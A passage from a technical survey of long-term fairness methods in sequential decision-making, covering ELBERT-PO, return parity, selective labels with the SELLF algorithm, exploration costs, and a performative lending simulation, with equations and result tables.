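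The objection applies only if demand changes. If a group's number of applicants stays the same in every round, its summed rate is its overall rate multiplied by the number of rounds. This is the case in Wen and colleagues' model, where the same people return to the bank each time. Equal opportunity is more vulnerable to the objection than demographic parity, because the number of qualified people can change even if the number of applicants doesn't.

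### Supply and demand

In each round, the *supply* $S_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ who receive the benefit, and the *demand* $N_g$ is the number who count as candidates for it. For equal opportunity in lending, demand is everyone who would repay, and supply is those among them who get a loan. For demographic parity, demand is all applicants, and supply is all approvals. In incident monitoring, demand is the incidents that occurred, and supply is the incidents discovered.

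Write $S_{g,t}$ and $N_{g,t}$ for the supply and demand in round $t$. Their expected totals under a policy are

$$\bar S_g = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[S_{g,0} + \gamma S_{g,1} + \gamma^2 S_{g,2} + \dots\right], \qquad \bar N_g = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[N_{g,0} + \gamma N_{g,1} + \gamma^2 N_{g,2} + \dots\right].$$

The *long-term benefit rate* of the group is $B_g = \bar S_g / \bar N_g$. The bias of a policy is the difference between the highest and lowest benefit rates, and the lender's problem is to maximise its return while keeping that bias within a limit $\delta$:

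$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_g B_g - \min_g B_g \le \delta,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return.

With a single round, this is the ordinary fairness rule. Equalised odds needs two supply and demand pairs, one for qualified people and one for unqualified people, each with its own limit.

Discounting brings back some of the unequal weighting that the ratio is meant to remove. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an approval counts about an eighth as much as one twenty rounds earlier, so the lender can raise a group's rate more by approving early applicants than late ones. Each rate is also a ratio of expected totals, not the rate on any one trajectory. If the college's two rounds were instead two equally likely trajectories, A's benefit rate would still be 83%, even though the college would accept only one in ten of A's qualified applicants on one of them.

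### A gradient without a Bellman equation

Standard methods evaluate a policy with the *Bellman equation*, which says that the expected total from now on is what this round adds plus the expected total from the next state on:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[c(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\right].$$

A learner can therefore summarise the whole future with one number per state. This doesn't work for a ratio. Group A's rate is 90 of 100 in the first round and 1 of 10 afterwards, which makes 91 of 110 overall, or 83%. If the later figure were 10 of 100, the later rate would still be 10%, but the overall rate would be 100 of 200, or 50%. The overall rate can't be calculated from the later rate alone, and neither can the difference between two groups' overall rates be calculated from their later rates alone. Methods for constrained Markov decision processes require a total, so Xu and colleagues could not apply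 them directly.

Supply and demand are each ordinary totals, however, and each has its own Bellman equation. Xu and colleagues use the chain rule to get from these totals to the gradient of the ratio:

$$\nabla B_g = \frac{\nabla \bar S_g}{\bar N_g} - \frac{\bar S_g}{\bar N_g^{\,2}}\,\nabla \bar N_g .$$

Their method, ELBERT-PO, replaces the limit with a penalty and maximises the return minus $\alpha\,(B_1 - B_2)^2$. Write $h$ for the squared difference. A policy gradient weights each decision by its advantage, so the new gradient needs only a new advantage:

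$$A^{\text{fair}} = A - \alpha \sum_g \frac{\partial h}{\partial B_g}\left[\frac{A^S_g}{\bar N_g} - \frac{\bar S_g}{\bar N_g^{\,2}}\,A^N_g\right].$$

Here $A$ is the usual advantage for the reward, and $A^S_g$ and $A^N_g$ are the corresponding advantages for supply and demand. PPO then runs as usual with $A^{\text{fair}}$. This requires two extra value networks for each group, besides the one for the reward. Because $A^S_g$ and $A^N_g$ cover all later rounds, the method accounts for delayed effects on fairness, which POCAR's penalties leave out.

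For example, suppose the college's overall rates are 91/110 and 19/110, and $\alpha = 50$. A qualified applicant from B arrives. The current policy accepts such applicants half the time, so accepting this one adds 0.5 more supply than average. The fairness part of the advantage is then $50 \times 2 \times 0.655 \times 0.5/110$, or about 0.30. If the ordinary advantage of accepting is −0.27, the total is +0.03, and the college becomes more likely to accept.

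Now suppose that accepting this applicant encourages one more person in B to become qualified later, and that the college will refuse that person. Demand rises, the fairness part falls to about 0.25 and the total becomes −0.02, so the college becomes more likely to refuse. If accepting the applicant instead led someone in B to drop out of the qualified pool, and the college would have refused that person, the total would be +0.08. The method can thus reward a decision-maker for shrinking the pool of qualified people in the disadvantaged group, as long as it would have refused the people who leave.

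Like POCAR, ELBERT-PO uses a fixed weight $\alpha$ and does not enforce $\delta$. In the experiments, $\alpha$ ranges from 10 to 200,000, and in some tests the bias rose again when $\alpha$ was too large.

A designer who wants a real limit can get one by choosing a range for the rates in advance. To keep every group's rate between 0.6 and 0.7, for example, it is enough to require

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t (S_g - 0.6\,N_g)\right] \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t (0.7\,N_g - S_g)\right] \ge 0$$

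for each group. These are limits on ordinary totals, so the Lagrangian methods and CPO apply, and the gap can't exceed 0.1. The drawback is that the range also rules out fair policies with higher or lower rates, so the designer may have to try several ranges.

### More than two groups

With five monitoring sites, the bias depends only on the site with the highest rate and the site with the lowest. If two sites have rates of 0.80 and 0.79, the gradient pushes down only the first until it drops below the second, and then switches. Xu and colleagues replace the maximum and minimum with smooth versions:

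$$b^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_g e^{\beta B_g} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_g e^{-\beta B_g}.$$

With $\beta = 20$, the value used in the experiments, the site at 0.80 receives about 55% of the downward push and the site at 0.79 about 45%, if the other sites are far below both.

For $M$ groups, the soft bias is never below the true bias and exceeds it by at most $2\log M/\beta$, which is 0.16 with five sites and $\beta = 20$. The soft bias is still lowest when all the rates are equal, so even an error of this size changes the size of the penalty but not the outcome that minimises it. In tests on the harder monitoring problem, $\beta = 1$ left a relatively large bias, while 20 and 100 ended at the same low level. With $\beta = 100$, learning was slightly slower at first and the reward was less stable.

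### Lower bias, by different routes

Xu and colleagues tested ELBERT-PO when they reran POCAR's experiments. It reduced the bias in lending to 0.02. On the harder vaccine problem, it was as fair as PPO with a reward penalty and got as much reward as PPO without one. On the harder monitoring problem, it had the lowest bias and the highest reward of all the methods.

The counts behind these rates show that bias can fall in different ways. In lending, the benefit rates of both groups rose. The disadvantaged group received many more loans but had slightly fewer qualified members than under plain PPO. With vaccines, the policy shifted doses from the advantaged group to the disadvantaged one. In monitoring, much of the improvement came from incidents becoming rarer at the worst-served site and more common at the best-served one. The policy missed the fewest incidents overall, but residents near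 the best-served site might not consider this change fairer.

A larger $\alpha$ slowed learning in most cases. The final reward rose with $\alpha$ in lending, rose slightly in the harder monitoring problem and fell with vaccines, so whether fairness lowers the reward depends on the problem. However, a higher reward under a penalty may again mean that plain PPO had not found the best policy.

### Equal returns for each group

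Another way to compare whole trajectories is to give each group a return of its own and require the returns to be close. Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, model each group as a separate decision process. The two processes have the same states and actions, but they may differ in where people start, how they respond and what reward they bring. *Return parity* requires

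$$\left|\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, \text{group } 0\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, \text{group } 1\right]\right| \le \epsilon .$$

(The survey by Gohar and colleagues prints the condition without the absolute value, which would let group 0 be worse off by any amount.)

Parity may be impossible. If one group starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 per round, the other starts in a state that gives none, and neither group can leave its state, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the gap is 10 under every policy. More generally, Chi and colleagues bound the gap in terms of the differences between the groups' rewards, the policies applied to them, and how often they visit each state. If the rewards and the policy are the same for both groups, only the difference in visits remains.

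Their method therefore trains a recommender to represent the two groups' states similarly inside its network. In simulations based on film and book ratings, with 32 recommendations per user, stronger alignment reduced the gap in user satisfaction between men and women and between younger and older users, but it also lowered overall satisfaction. Good alignment alone does not guarantee equal returns, because the bound applies to the states users reach, while the method aligns the network's representations of those states.

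In these experiments the reward is the user's rating, so the platform and its users want the same thing. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, object that the decision-maker and the people affected often have different aims, as a judge and a defendant do, and that fairness should then depend on what the groups want. Chi and colleagues' suggestion for predictive policing is open to this objection. The reward would be the share of predicted crimes that officers discover, and two neighbourhoods could have the same share while one endures far more policing.

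Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the two aims separate, as Wen and colleagues did. The bank maximises its profit, while the constraint compares the expected number of loans per applicant in each group. Their main result is that, with high probability, their algorithm stays within the limit in every episode of learning, provided that it starts from a known policy that meets the limit with a margin, such as approving everyone.

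The algorithm checks the worst case for each pair of groups, using a high estimate for one and a low estimate for the other. Suppose the estimated returns are 6.0 and 5.8, and each may be off by 0.3. The gap could be as large as $6.3 - 5.5 = 0.8$, so the policy is allowed if $\epsilon$ is 1 but not if it is 0.5. The bank keeps approving everyone while the estimates are too uncertain.

This initial period can be very long. The bound on its length grows with the fifth power of both the horizon and the number of groups. For ten rounds, two groups, five score levels and a margin of 1, it is about 800 million episodes, ignoring constants. In Satija and colleagues' lending simulation, the algorithm did far better than this bound. It almost never broke the limit, and its regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes. A bank that trusted its estimates had very low regret but broke the limit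 many times.

For larger problems, Satija and colleagues adapt CPO's trust-region step by changing one group's policy at a time and comparing the result with the other group's current return. Chi and colleagues had tried CPO for return parity, but training did not converge. In practice, Satija and colleagues use two approximations that need less computation, one of them with a Lagrange multiplier. These approximations no longer guarantee fairness in every episode.

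Their navigation experiment shows a serious weakness of equal returns. Small simulated agents could take a short cut through a maze, while large ones had to take a longer route. The fair methods held back the small agents' learning until the large ones could reach the goal reliably. Satija and colleagues warn that their approach may penalise the better-off group instead of helping the worse-off one. Blandin and Kash call this a violation of the "no-harm" principle, because it makes one group worse off without benefiting anyone. Eaton and colleagues avoid this problem by setting a minimum return for each group.

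### An outside comparison

Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024) tested several of these methods side by side in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*. Their own method, Bisimulator, keeps the learning algorithm unchanged but adjusts the rewards, and optionally the credit scores that the lender sees, until the two groups look alike in their rewards and in how their states change. Under the adjusted rewards, the difference between the groups' returns can't exceed a measure of how much the groups differ in these two respects. This bound doesn't cover the original rewards, so the evidence for fairness under them comes from experiments.

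The table gives averages over ten training runs. The approval gap is the difference between the groups' acceptance rates, over the whole episode, among people who would repay or graduate. In the admissions problem, applicants can pay to raise their test scores, and one group has less money to do so.

| Method | Return (loans) | Approval gap (loans) | Credit score gap | Return (admissions) | Approval gap (admissions) |
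|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,869 | 0.54 | 3.02 | 194 | 0.78 |
| POCAR | 3,366 | 0.06 | 2.31 | 172 | 0.14 |
| PPO with equal returns (Satija and colleagues) | 3,440 | 0.25 | 2.52 | 152 | 0.34 |
| ELBERT-PO | 3,636 | 0.02 | 2.28 | 202 | 0.08 |
| Bisimulator with PPO | 3,583 | 0.00 | 2.24 | 192 | 0.00 |

ELBERT-PO also performed strongly in another group's tests, although Bisimulator did slightly better on the approval gap. The comparison favours ELBERT-PO because it tries to reduce that gap, while the equal-returns method has a different target. POCAR's results varied widely between runs, so its approval gap in lending may not really be larger than ELBERT-PO's.

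The credit score gap measures the distance between the groups' score distributions at the end of an episode. ELBERT-PO gave the groups nearly equal benefit rates, approving 100% of one group's good borrowers and 98% of the other's, but the groups' scores still ended far apart.

### Injustices that each measure misses

Each measure can be zero while one group fares badly. Every case in the table has two rounds, and the figures are the numbers of qualified applicants accepted.

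| Group A | Group B | Difference in summed rates | Sum of absolute gaps | Gap in benefit rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100, then 1 of 10 | 10 of 100, then 9 of 10 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.65 |
| 0 of 1, then 100 of 100 | 0 of 100, then 1 of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 50 of 100, then 50 of 100 | 0 of 100, then 100 of 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 50 of 100, then 50 of 100 | 50 of 100, then 5 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Return parity gives the first of the three measures if the reward is a group's acceptance rate in each round. If the reward is the number of acceptances instead, return parity detects every case except the third, but it also requires equal numbers of acceptances from groups of very different sizes.

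In the third case, the college refuses everyone from B in the first round and makes up for it in the second. The benefit rates end up equal, but that does not help the people it refused. Only the absolute gaps detect this, so ELBERT is not always better than adding up disparities. A designer worried about both problems could limit the benefit-rate gap over the whole trajectory and the disparity in each round. The time limit also matters, because an algorithm can be fair up to a fixed number of decisions and biased from then on (*Towards Responsible AI*, 2025).

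In the last case, nine tenths of B's qualified applicants have disappeared by the second round, and all three measures are zero. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not include the size of demand. They propose adding a reward for keeping the disadvantaged group's demand high, which is easy because demand is an ordinary total. They did not need it in their experiments, where the number of qualified borrowers in the disadvantaged group fell only mildly. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* measures fairness by comparing the groups' expected total gains in qualification. Those gains add up round by round, so they have a Bellman equation.

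## Loan repayment seen only for approved applicants

A lender bound by equal opportunity has to know how many qualified people it has turned down, but it learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. It affects equal opportunity and qualification rate parity, but not demographic parity, which depends only on approvals. Most of the lending methods described so far avoid the problem by assuming that the lender also knows which refused applicants would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, by Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, drops this assumption.

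### What the lender's records leave out

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans. The lender never sees the fourth row of this table, and the last row contains a model's estimates of it.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 80 | 40 |
| Approved and repaid | 52 | 29 |
| Refused | 20 | 60 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 8 | 20 |
| Refused, model predicts repayment | 9 | 32 |

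Overall, 60% of group 1 and 49% of group 0 are qualified, a gap of 11 percentage points. Among approved applicants, the shares are 65% for group 1 and about 73% for group 0, so group 0 looks better qualified. A lender can equalise these two shares among approved applicants by changing whom it approves, without anyone becoming more qualified.

Equal opportunity is even harder to measure. The lender approved 52 of the 60 qualified people in group 1 (87%) and 29 of the 49 in group 0 (59%). But the only people it knows to be qualified are people it approved. Write $a=1$ for an approval and $y=1$ for someone who would repay. Among approved applicants,

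$$\Pr(a=1 \mid y=1,\, a=1) = 1$$

in both groups, so the measured disparity is zero under every policy. A limit on it can never bind, and a penalty on it never applies.

### How prediction errors hide a gap

Valdrighi and colleagues fill in the missing outcomes with a *label predictor*, a model that estimates from an applicant's features and group whether they would have repaid. Let $\hat y$ be the predicted outcome. The lender uses the true outcome where it has one and the prediction elsewhere:

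$$\tilde y = a\,y + (1-a)\,\hat y = y + (1-a)(\hat y - y).$$

The last term matters only for refused applicants. They make up a share $r_i$ of group $i$, and the average of $\hat y - y$ among them is the predictor's error $\epsilon_i$, which is positive if the predictor is too optimistic. The recorded qualification rate of the group is therefore its true rate plus $r_i\epsilon_i$. Let $\Delta$ be the true gap, group 1 minus group 0, and $\tilde\Delta$ the recorded one. Then

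$$\tilde\Delta = \Delta + r_1\epsilon_1 - r_0\epsilon_0 .$$

In the example, the predictor counts one repayer too many among the 20 refused applicants in group 1 and twelve too many among the 60 in group 0. So $r_1 = 0.2$, $\epsilon_1 = 0.05$, $r_0 = 0.6$ and $\epsilon_0 = 0.2$, and

$$\tilde\Delta = 0.11 + 0.01 - 0.12 = 0.$$

Both groups appear to be 61% qualified. After ten such rounds, a lender that limits total disparity to 1.0 would have recorded a total of zero, while the true total was 1.1.

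A large error does little harm in a group that the lender rarely refuses, and errors cancel if $r_i\epsilon_i$ is the same in both groups. But a learning algorithm can exploit the errors by refusing more people where the predictor overestimates repayment, which shrinks the recorded gap without making anyone more qualified.

The same errors can also exaggerate a disparity. In the example, the recorded approval rates among qualified people are 52 of 61 and 29 of 61, so the equal-opportunity gap appears to be 0.38 when it is 0.27.

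### SELLF

The true qualification gap stays within a tolerance $\omega$ if the recorded gap and the distortion $r_1\epsilon_1 - r_0\epsilon_0$ are both within $\omega/2$. The lender can check the recorded gap directly, but to estimate the distortion it needs the predictor's error on people whose outcomes it never saw.

*Inverse propensity weighting* estimates that error from approved applicants by giving more weight to those who resemble applicants the lender usually refuses. Suppose half of a group's applicants have low scores and half have high scores, and the lender approves low scorers with probability 0.1 and high scorers with probability 0.9. Each approved low scorer then represents nine refused ones and gets a weight of 9, while each approved high scorer gets a weight of 1/9.

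This works only if anyone the lender might refuse had some chance of approval under an earlier policy, which is called the *overlap* assumption. A fixed cut-off score violates it. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) simulated a bank that learned from the borrowers above its first cut-off and needed 70% of loans to be repaid. If that cut-off was 650 or higher, the rule the bank learned satisfied demographic parity but was nearly useless, however much data the bank had. They also prove that a learning method that changes its rule only after errors on its training data may never approve the kinds of people it has always refused.

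SELLF, the algorithm that Valdrighi and colleagues propose, trains its predictor with these weights and its policy with PPO. Like POCAR, it lowers the advantage of decisions when disparity is too high, which here means a recorded disparity above $\omega/2$. It also penalises the average squared weight among approved applicants, known as the Rényi divergence, multiplied by the group's rejection rate. In the example with high and low scores, the average squared weight is 8.1. It would be 1.2 if the lender instead approved the two kinds of applicants with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The penalty therefore keeps accepted and rejected applicants similar and encourages the lender to approve more people.

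Valdrighi and colleagues tested different strengths of this penalty in lending, using *accuracy parity*, which requires equal shares of correct decisions in both groups. Without the penalty, the largest weight in the disadvantaged group rose above 150, so a single borrower could dominate the estimate. A penalty strength of 0.1 gave the lowest true disparity. At 0.2, the lender approved so many people that true disparity was the highest of all the settings.

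SELLF limits disparity in each round, $|\Delta_t| \le \omega$, but does not attempt to limit the total across rounds. The idea would also work for a cumulative constraint, because the true total can exceed the recorded total by at most the sum of the distortions.

Its guarantee is also too weak to cover the experiments. Training lasted 500,000 decisions. Even if the lender had approved everyone and seen 250,000 outcomes per group, the margin for statistical error in the lending problem would be about 0.14. With $\omega = 0.05$, the products of each group's rejection rate and error bound may add up to at most 0.025, so the lender could refuse fewer than one applicant in ten. The bound also limits only overestimates of repayment, although the proof treats it as limiting errors in both directions. A predictor could therefore satisfy the bound while greatly underestimating repayment in a group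 the lender has long excluded.

SELLF bases its weights on the chance that at least one of ten earlier policies would have approved the applicant, which keeps the weights from becoming huge. But each application in its data faced only one policy. If all ten policies approve low scores with probability 0.1 and high scores with probability 0.9, applicants with high scores are nine times as likely to be approved as those with low scores. The formula gives a ratio of only about 1.5, so the weights correct too little.

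### Lending, bail and exam preparation

Valdrighi and colleagues compared SELLF with PPO, POCAR, FOCOPS and ELBERT in three simulations that start from real data but use invented reactions:

- In lending, a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by one level and earns the lender 0.2, while a default lowers the score by one level and costs 0.8. The measure is equal opportunity.
- In the recidivism problem, based on American court records, the agent chooses between bail and jail. People who reoffend on bail move up a category of prior offences. The measure is accuracy parity.
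- In admissions, the agent fills a programme that prepares students for Brazil's national exam, and it sees results only for those it admits. A place makes a student likelier to pass later. The measure is qualification rate parity.

The table shows the average true disparity over time and the final reward, which includes a starting amount of 1,000. One version of POCAR has access to all the true outcomes. The restricted version of SELLF rejects every applicant whose approval probability is below 25%, which violates the overlap assumption.

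| Method | Disparity (loans) | Reward (loans) | Disparity (bail) | Reward (bail) | Disparity (admissions) | Reward (admissions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.38 | 1,625 | 0.09 | 999 | 0.15 | 1,220 |
| POCAR | 0.37 | 1,627 | 0.06 | 839 | 0.14 | 1,203 |
| FOCOPS | 0.41 | 1,627 | 0.13 | 1,000 | 0.18 | 1,162 |
| ELBERT | 0.30 | 1,630 | 0.12 | 758 | 0.18 | 1,211 |
| POCAR with true outcomes | 0.05 | 1,157 | 0.08 | 920 | 0.12 | 1,069 |
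| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 | 0.05 | 991 | 0.12 | 1,132 |
| SELLF, restricted | 0.05 | 1,326 | 0.02 | 956 | 0.14 | 1,158 |

In lending, POCAR and ELBERT did little better than plain PPO. They measured equal opportunity only among approved applicants, where it always holds, so their penalties had nothing to correct. The same methods nearly closed the approval gap in tests by Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues, where outcomes were known. The lending results are strong evidence that missing outcomes can stop a fairness method from working, but weaker evidence for SELLF's particular design, because POCAR and ELBERT had no label predictor.

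SELLF came close to the version of POCAR that has full information, but its profit was about 60% lower than PPO's (246 versus 625, excluding the starting amount). When Valdrighi and colleagues switched the lending problem to accuracy parity, plain PPO had a disparity of 0.04 and SELLF had 0.07. A lender that seeks correct decisions for its own profit already comes close to accuracy parity, and SELLF's extra approvals increased the disparity.

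No agent made a profit in the recidivism problem. FOCOPS finished with exactly 1,000 every time, which suggests that it granted bail to nobody. A refusal counts as correct if the person would have reoffended, so if everyone is refused, the disparity equals the difference between the groups' reoffending rates, which was 0.13 in this simulation. In a version with equal opportunity, FOCOPS and the restricted SELLF reached perfect parity by jailing everyone. Valdrighi and colleagues note that such a policy meets the constraint but may be unethical.

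In admissions, no method reached the limit of 0.05. Even when it saw the true outcomes, POCAR got no closer than 0.12, so missing data was not the main obstacle. Valdrighi and colleagues explain that a student's chance of passing depends heavily on where they start and on how the simulation changes it, which leaves the agent little influence. A limit in every round is especially hard to meet for qualification rates, since the first round's gap is fixed. In lending, the qualification gap started at 0.43, and every method averaged 0.42.

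SELLF wasn't always the best choice, even where the limit was attainable. In admissions with equal opportunity, FOCOPS had a higher reward than SELLF (1,212 versus 1,161) and a slightly higher disparity (0.05 versus 0.04). Differences this small are hard to interpret because Valdrighi and colleagues trained each algorithm in the main comparison only once and evaluated it ten times. The averages also don't show whether a policy met the limit in every round.

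### Who pays for the information

To satisfy the overlap assumption, a lender has to approve some people it expects to default. Like the coin tosses in Wen and colleagues' method, this can damage the borrowers' credit, and it costs the lender money. Random decisions can also hurt good applicants, since a policy that approves the safest borrowers with probability 0.9 turns away one in ten of them.

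Deciding every application at random would provide the best data, but Kilbertus and colleagues call this unacceptable, since in criminal justice it would mean releasing defendants at random. They propose approving everyone the current model predicts will repay and deciding at random only for the rest. This protects good applicants and still gives everyone else some chance of approval.

Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, see legal risks in any such randomness. Two people with the same features can receive different decisions, which might violate European non-discrimination law, and better treatment of the group later may not excuse an unfair decision now. The benefit can also come too late. In the experiments by Kilbertus and colleagues, random policies overtook the fixed rule only around the fiftieth round. Lee and colleagues still argue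 that a lender shouldn't penalise applicants for its own lack of data about people like them. One of their proposals limits exploration to applicants whose chance of repayment might be above the cut-off, given the uncertainty in the prediction.

Their simulation of ten quarters of lending offers little evidence that exploration helps. As the measurement bias in the repayment data grew, three exploring lenders performed about as well as one that did not explore. A lender that also counted the estimated consequences of its refusals was fairer and earned more. That result is hard to interpret, however, because the paper's definition of utility penalises refusing someone who would repay, while its training objective rewards such refusals.

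Experimental loans may benefit the people who get them. Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, worked with a South African lender that charged 200% a year. Loan officers marked each rejected applicant as clearly or marginally uncreditworthy, and a computer randomly told them to approve some of the marginal ones. The officers complied in 53% of those cases. Six to twelve months later, the people selected for approval were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry, but they also had more depression and stress. The loans appear to have been profitable, though much less so than the lender's usual ones.

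The lender did not tell applicants that chance played a part, even though the median loan was 40% of the median borrower's monthly income. *Small individual loans and mental health* (Fernald, Hamad and colleagues, 2008) studied 257 of the rejected applicants, a small sample from one market. The lender also learned nothing about the applicants it considered clearly uncreditworthy, because none of them had a chance of approval. The restricted version of SELLF likewise learns nothing about applicants who have no chance of approval.

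The burden of learning may also fall mainly on one group. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, consider two groups of patients who can receive the same poor treatment, though each group also has a better treatment of its own. Suppose each trial of the poor treatment causes a loss of 0.1 for a patient in group A and 0.3 for a patient in group B. Doctors would need 90 trials to rule it out for A alone and 10 to rule it out for B alone, because a larger difference is easier to detect. The plan with the lowest total loss, or regret, runs all 90 trials on A, and B uses the results without any trials of its own. Baek and Farias prove that, under broad conditions, every policy that minimises total regret in the long run leaves at least one group with no benefit from the shared data.

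They propose the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the groups' savings compared with learning alone. If B takes $q$ of the 90 trials, A saves $0.1q$ and B saves $0.3(10-q)$. The product is largest at $q = 5$, so A takes 85 trials and B takes 5. The total cost rises from 9 to 10. *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) instead minimises the largest regret of any group. SELLF has no comparable rule for dividing the cost of exploration between groups.

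Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, give auditors a way to test, without any exploration, whether an existing rule could be efficient under any possible set of missing outcomes. If it could not, their method constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This result uses demographic parity, which does not depend on repayment, and it does not model how the population reacts.

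The range of possible qualification rates can be very wide. In the example at the start, anywhere from none to all of the refused applicants might have repaid, so the true rate could be between 52% and 72% in group 1 and between 29% and 89% in group 0. The lender therefore cannot tell from the records alone which group is better qualified.

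## Wealth and qualification instead of approvals as the constrained quantity

A fairness constraint can apply to what happens to people after a decision instead of to the decision itself. Yin and colleagues did this by targeting qualification rate parity. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of constraint in one simulated lending market, where how often people apply depends on how their group has fared.

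### Who applies and who grows richer

Eutopia has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose starting wealth comes from the Adult census records. All amounts are in thousands of dollars. Wealth starts between 10 and 200, and men have 13.2 more than women on average. A typical loan is 30. A borrower who repays earns 35% by investing the money and pays 18% in interest, so the borrower gains 5.1 and the lender 5.4. A default costs the lender the whole 30 but leaves the borrower no poorer. If person $i$ has default probability $d_i$ and gains $\kappa_i$ from a repaid loan, their expected change in wealth in one round is

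$$\Pr(\text{apply}) \times \Pr(\text{approve}) \times (1-d_i)\,\kappa_i .$$

This is never negative, so the worst that can happen to a group in Eutopia is that it falls behind other groups. In Liu and colleagues' model, loans could also lower a group's mean score.

Default risk falls from 25% for the poorest members of each group to 5% for the richest, and each person's risk stays the same for the whole run. The lender breaks even at a risk of about 15.3%, so roughly half of each group is profitable. Men and women have the same range of risks, so a lender gains nothing on a single loan by preferring either group.

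The groups differ in how often they apply. For group $g$ with mean wealth $\mu_g$, the application rate at time $t$ is

$$I_g(t) = f(\mu_g) + 0.3\sum_{t_j} e^{-2(t-t_j)},$$

where the $t_j$ are the times of past approvals in the group. Each approval encourages further applications, but the effect almost disappears within four units of time. (Statisticians call this a Hawkes process.) The lasting influence comes from the base rate $f$, which rises with the group's wealth relative to the average of the two groups. At equal wealth, each group has a base rate of 8 applications per unit of time. If men are 25% above the average and women 25% below it, the base rates are 12 and 4.

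More applications bring more loans, and more loans bring more wealth, so a small lead grows even if the lender treats everyone alike. When Palit and colleagues had the lender approve everyone, men's wealth grew ten times as fast as women's and the gap reached 3,263.

### Letting the transition model depend on the policy

Palit and colleagues let the transition model $P_\pi(s' \mid s,a)$ depend on the policy as well as on the state and action. They call the result a *performative* Markov decision process because deploying a policy changes the population it applies to.

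Suppose a bank announces a stricter cut-off for women, and women who hear about it stay away. The policy has changed who applies, perhaps before the bank has refused anyone. Palit and colleagues object to trying to restore the ordinary model by adding the application rate to the state, because a lender can't observe this rate directly and a group that stops applying produces no data. Two policies could then treat every actual applicant identically and still lead to different levels of wealth.

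The people in Eutopia, however, respond to their group's wealth and recent approvals rather than to announcements. The simulator also gives the lender both groups' mean wealth and application rates. A state that included everyone's wealth and the recent approvals would be enough to predict the next round without reference to the policy. In this respect Eutopia resembles Yin and colleagues' simulations, where the population also reacts to decisions. Its main additions are that the applicant pool changes and that one of the learners anticipates this.

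That learner uses *performative policy gradient*. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $R$ the total reward of a trajectory. If both the decisions and the transitions depend on $\theta$, the gradient of the expected reward has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_t \Big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\Big)\right].$$

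Standard policy gradient includes only the first part. The anticipating learner includes the second by simulating a simplified copy of the population and calculating how a change in the policy would affect later wealth and applications. To do this, it needs the equations that govern the population's response. L-UCBFair had to learn about that response from experience, as a real lender would.

### Limits on wealth and on approvals

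For the wealth constraint, the disparity $C$ is the gap in mean wealth divided by average wealth, and the limit $d$ is 0.12. For equal opportunity, $C$ is the usual approval gap, with a limit of 0.10. The lender maximises

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_t] - \lambda\,C_t\right).$$

The limit does not appear here because, for a given $\lambda$, it does not affect which policy is best. It enters through the multiplier, which the lender updates after each episode:

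$$\lambda_{k+1} = \min\left\{10,\;\max\left\{10^{-4},\;\lambda_k + 0.1\,\frac{C_k-d}{d}\right\}\right\}.$$

A relative wealth gap of 0.24 raises $\lambda$ by 0.1, while perfect equality lowers it by 0.1.

The wealth gap at any time equals the initial gap plus the later differences between the groups' gains. A limit on the wealth gap is therefore cumulative in a different sense from a limit on the sum of disparities. One group's later gains can offset the other's earlier gains, but the lender must still account for the gap that remains at the end.

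One loan hardly changes a group's mean wealth, so during training the lender gets a bonus for each expected gain in the poorer group and pays a penalty for each one in the richer group. For an average loan to someone with default risk $d_i$, the reward is about

$$30\left[0.18(1-d_i) - d_i\right] \pm \lambda(1-d_i).$$

If the lender knew everyone's risk and considered only this reward, it would approve the following people.

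| $\lambda$ | Richer group | Poorer group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | risk below 15.3% | risk below 15.3% |
| 1.87 | risk below 10.5% | risk below 19.5% |
| 10 | nobody | everybody |

### Results after 3,000 episodes

Each learner trained for 1,000 episodes and then kept learning during a deployment of another 3,000. Wealth carried over between episodes, so the deployment was one long trajectory. Palit and colleagues repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. The table gives means and, where the paper reports them, standard deviations. The last column divides the growth of men's wealth by the growth of women's.

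| Learner | Constraint | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipating | none | 7.5 ± 0.2 | 1,181 ± 110 | 4.7 |
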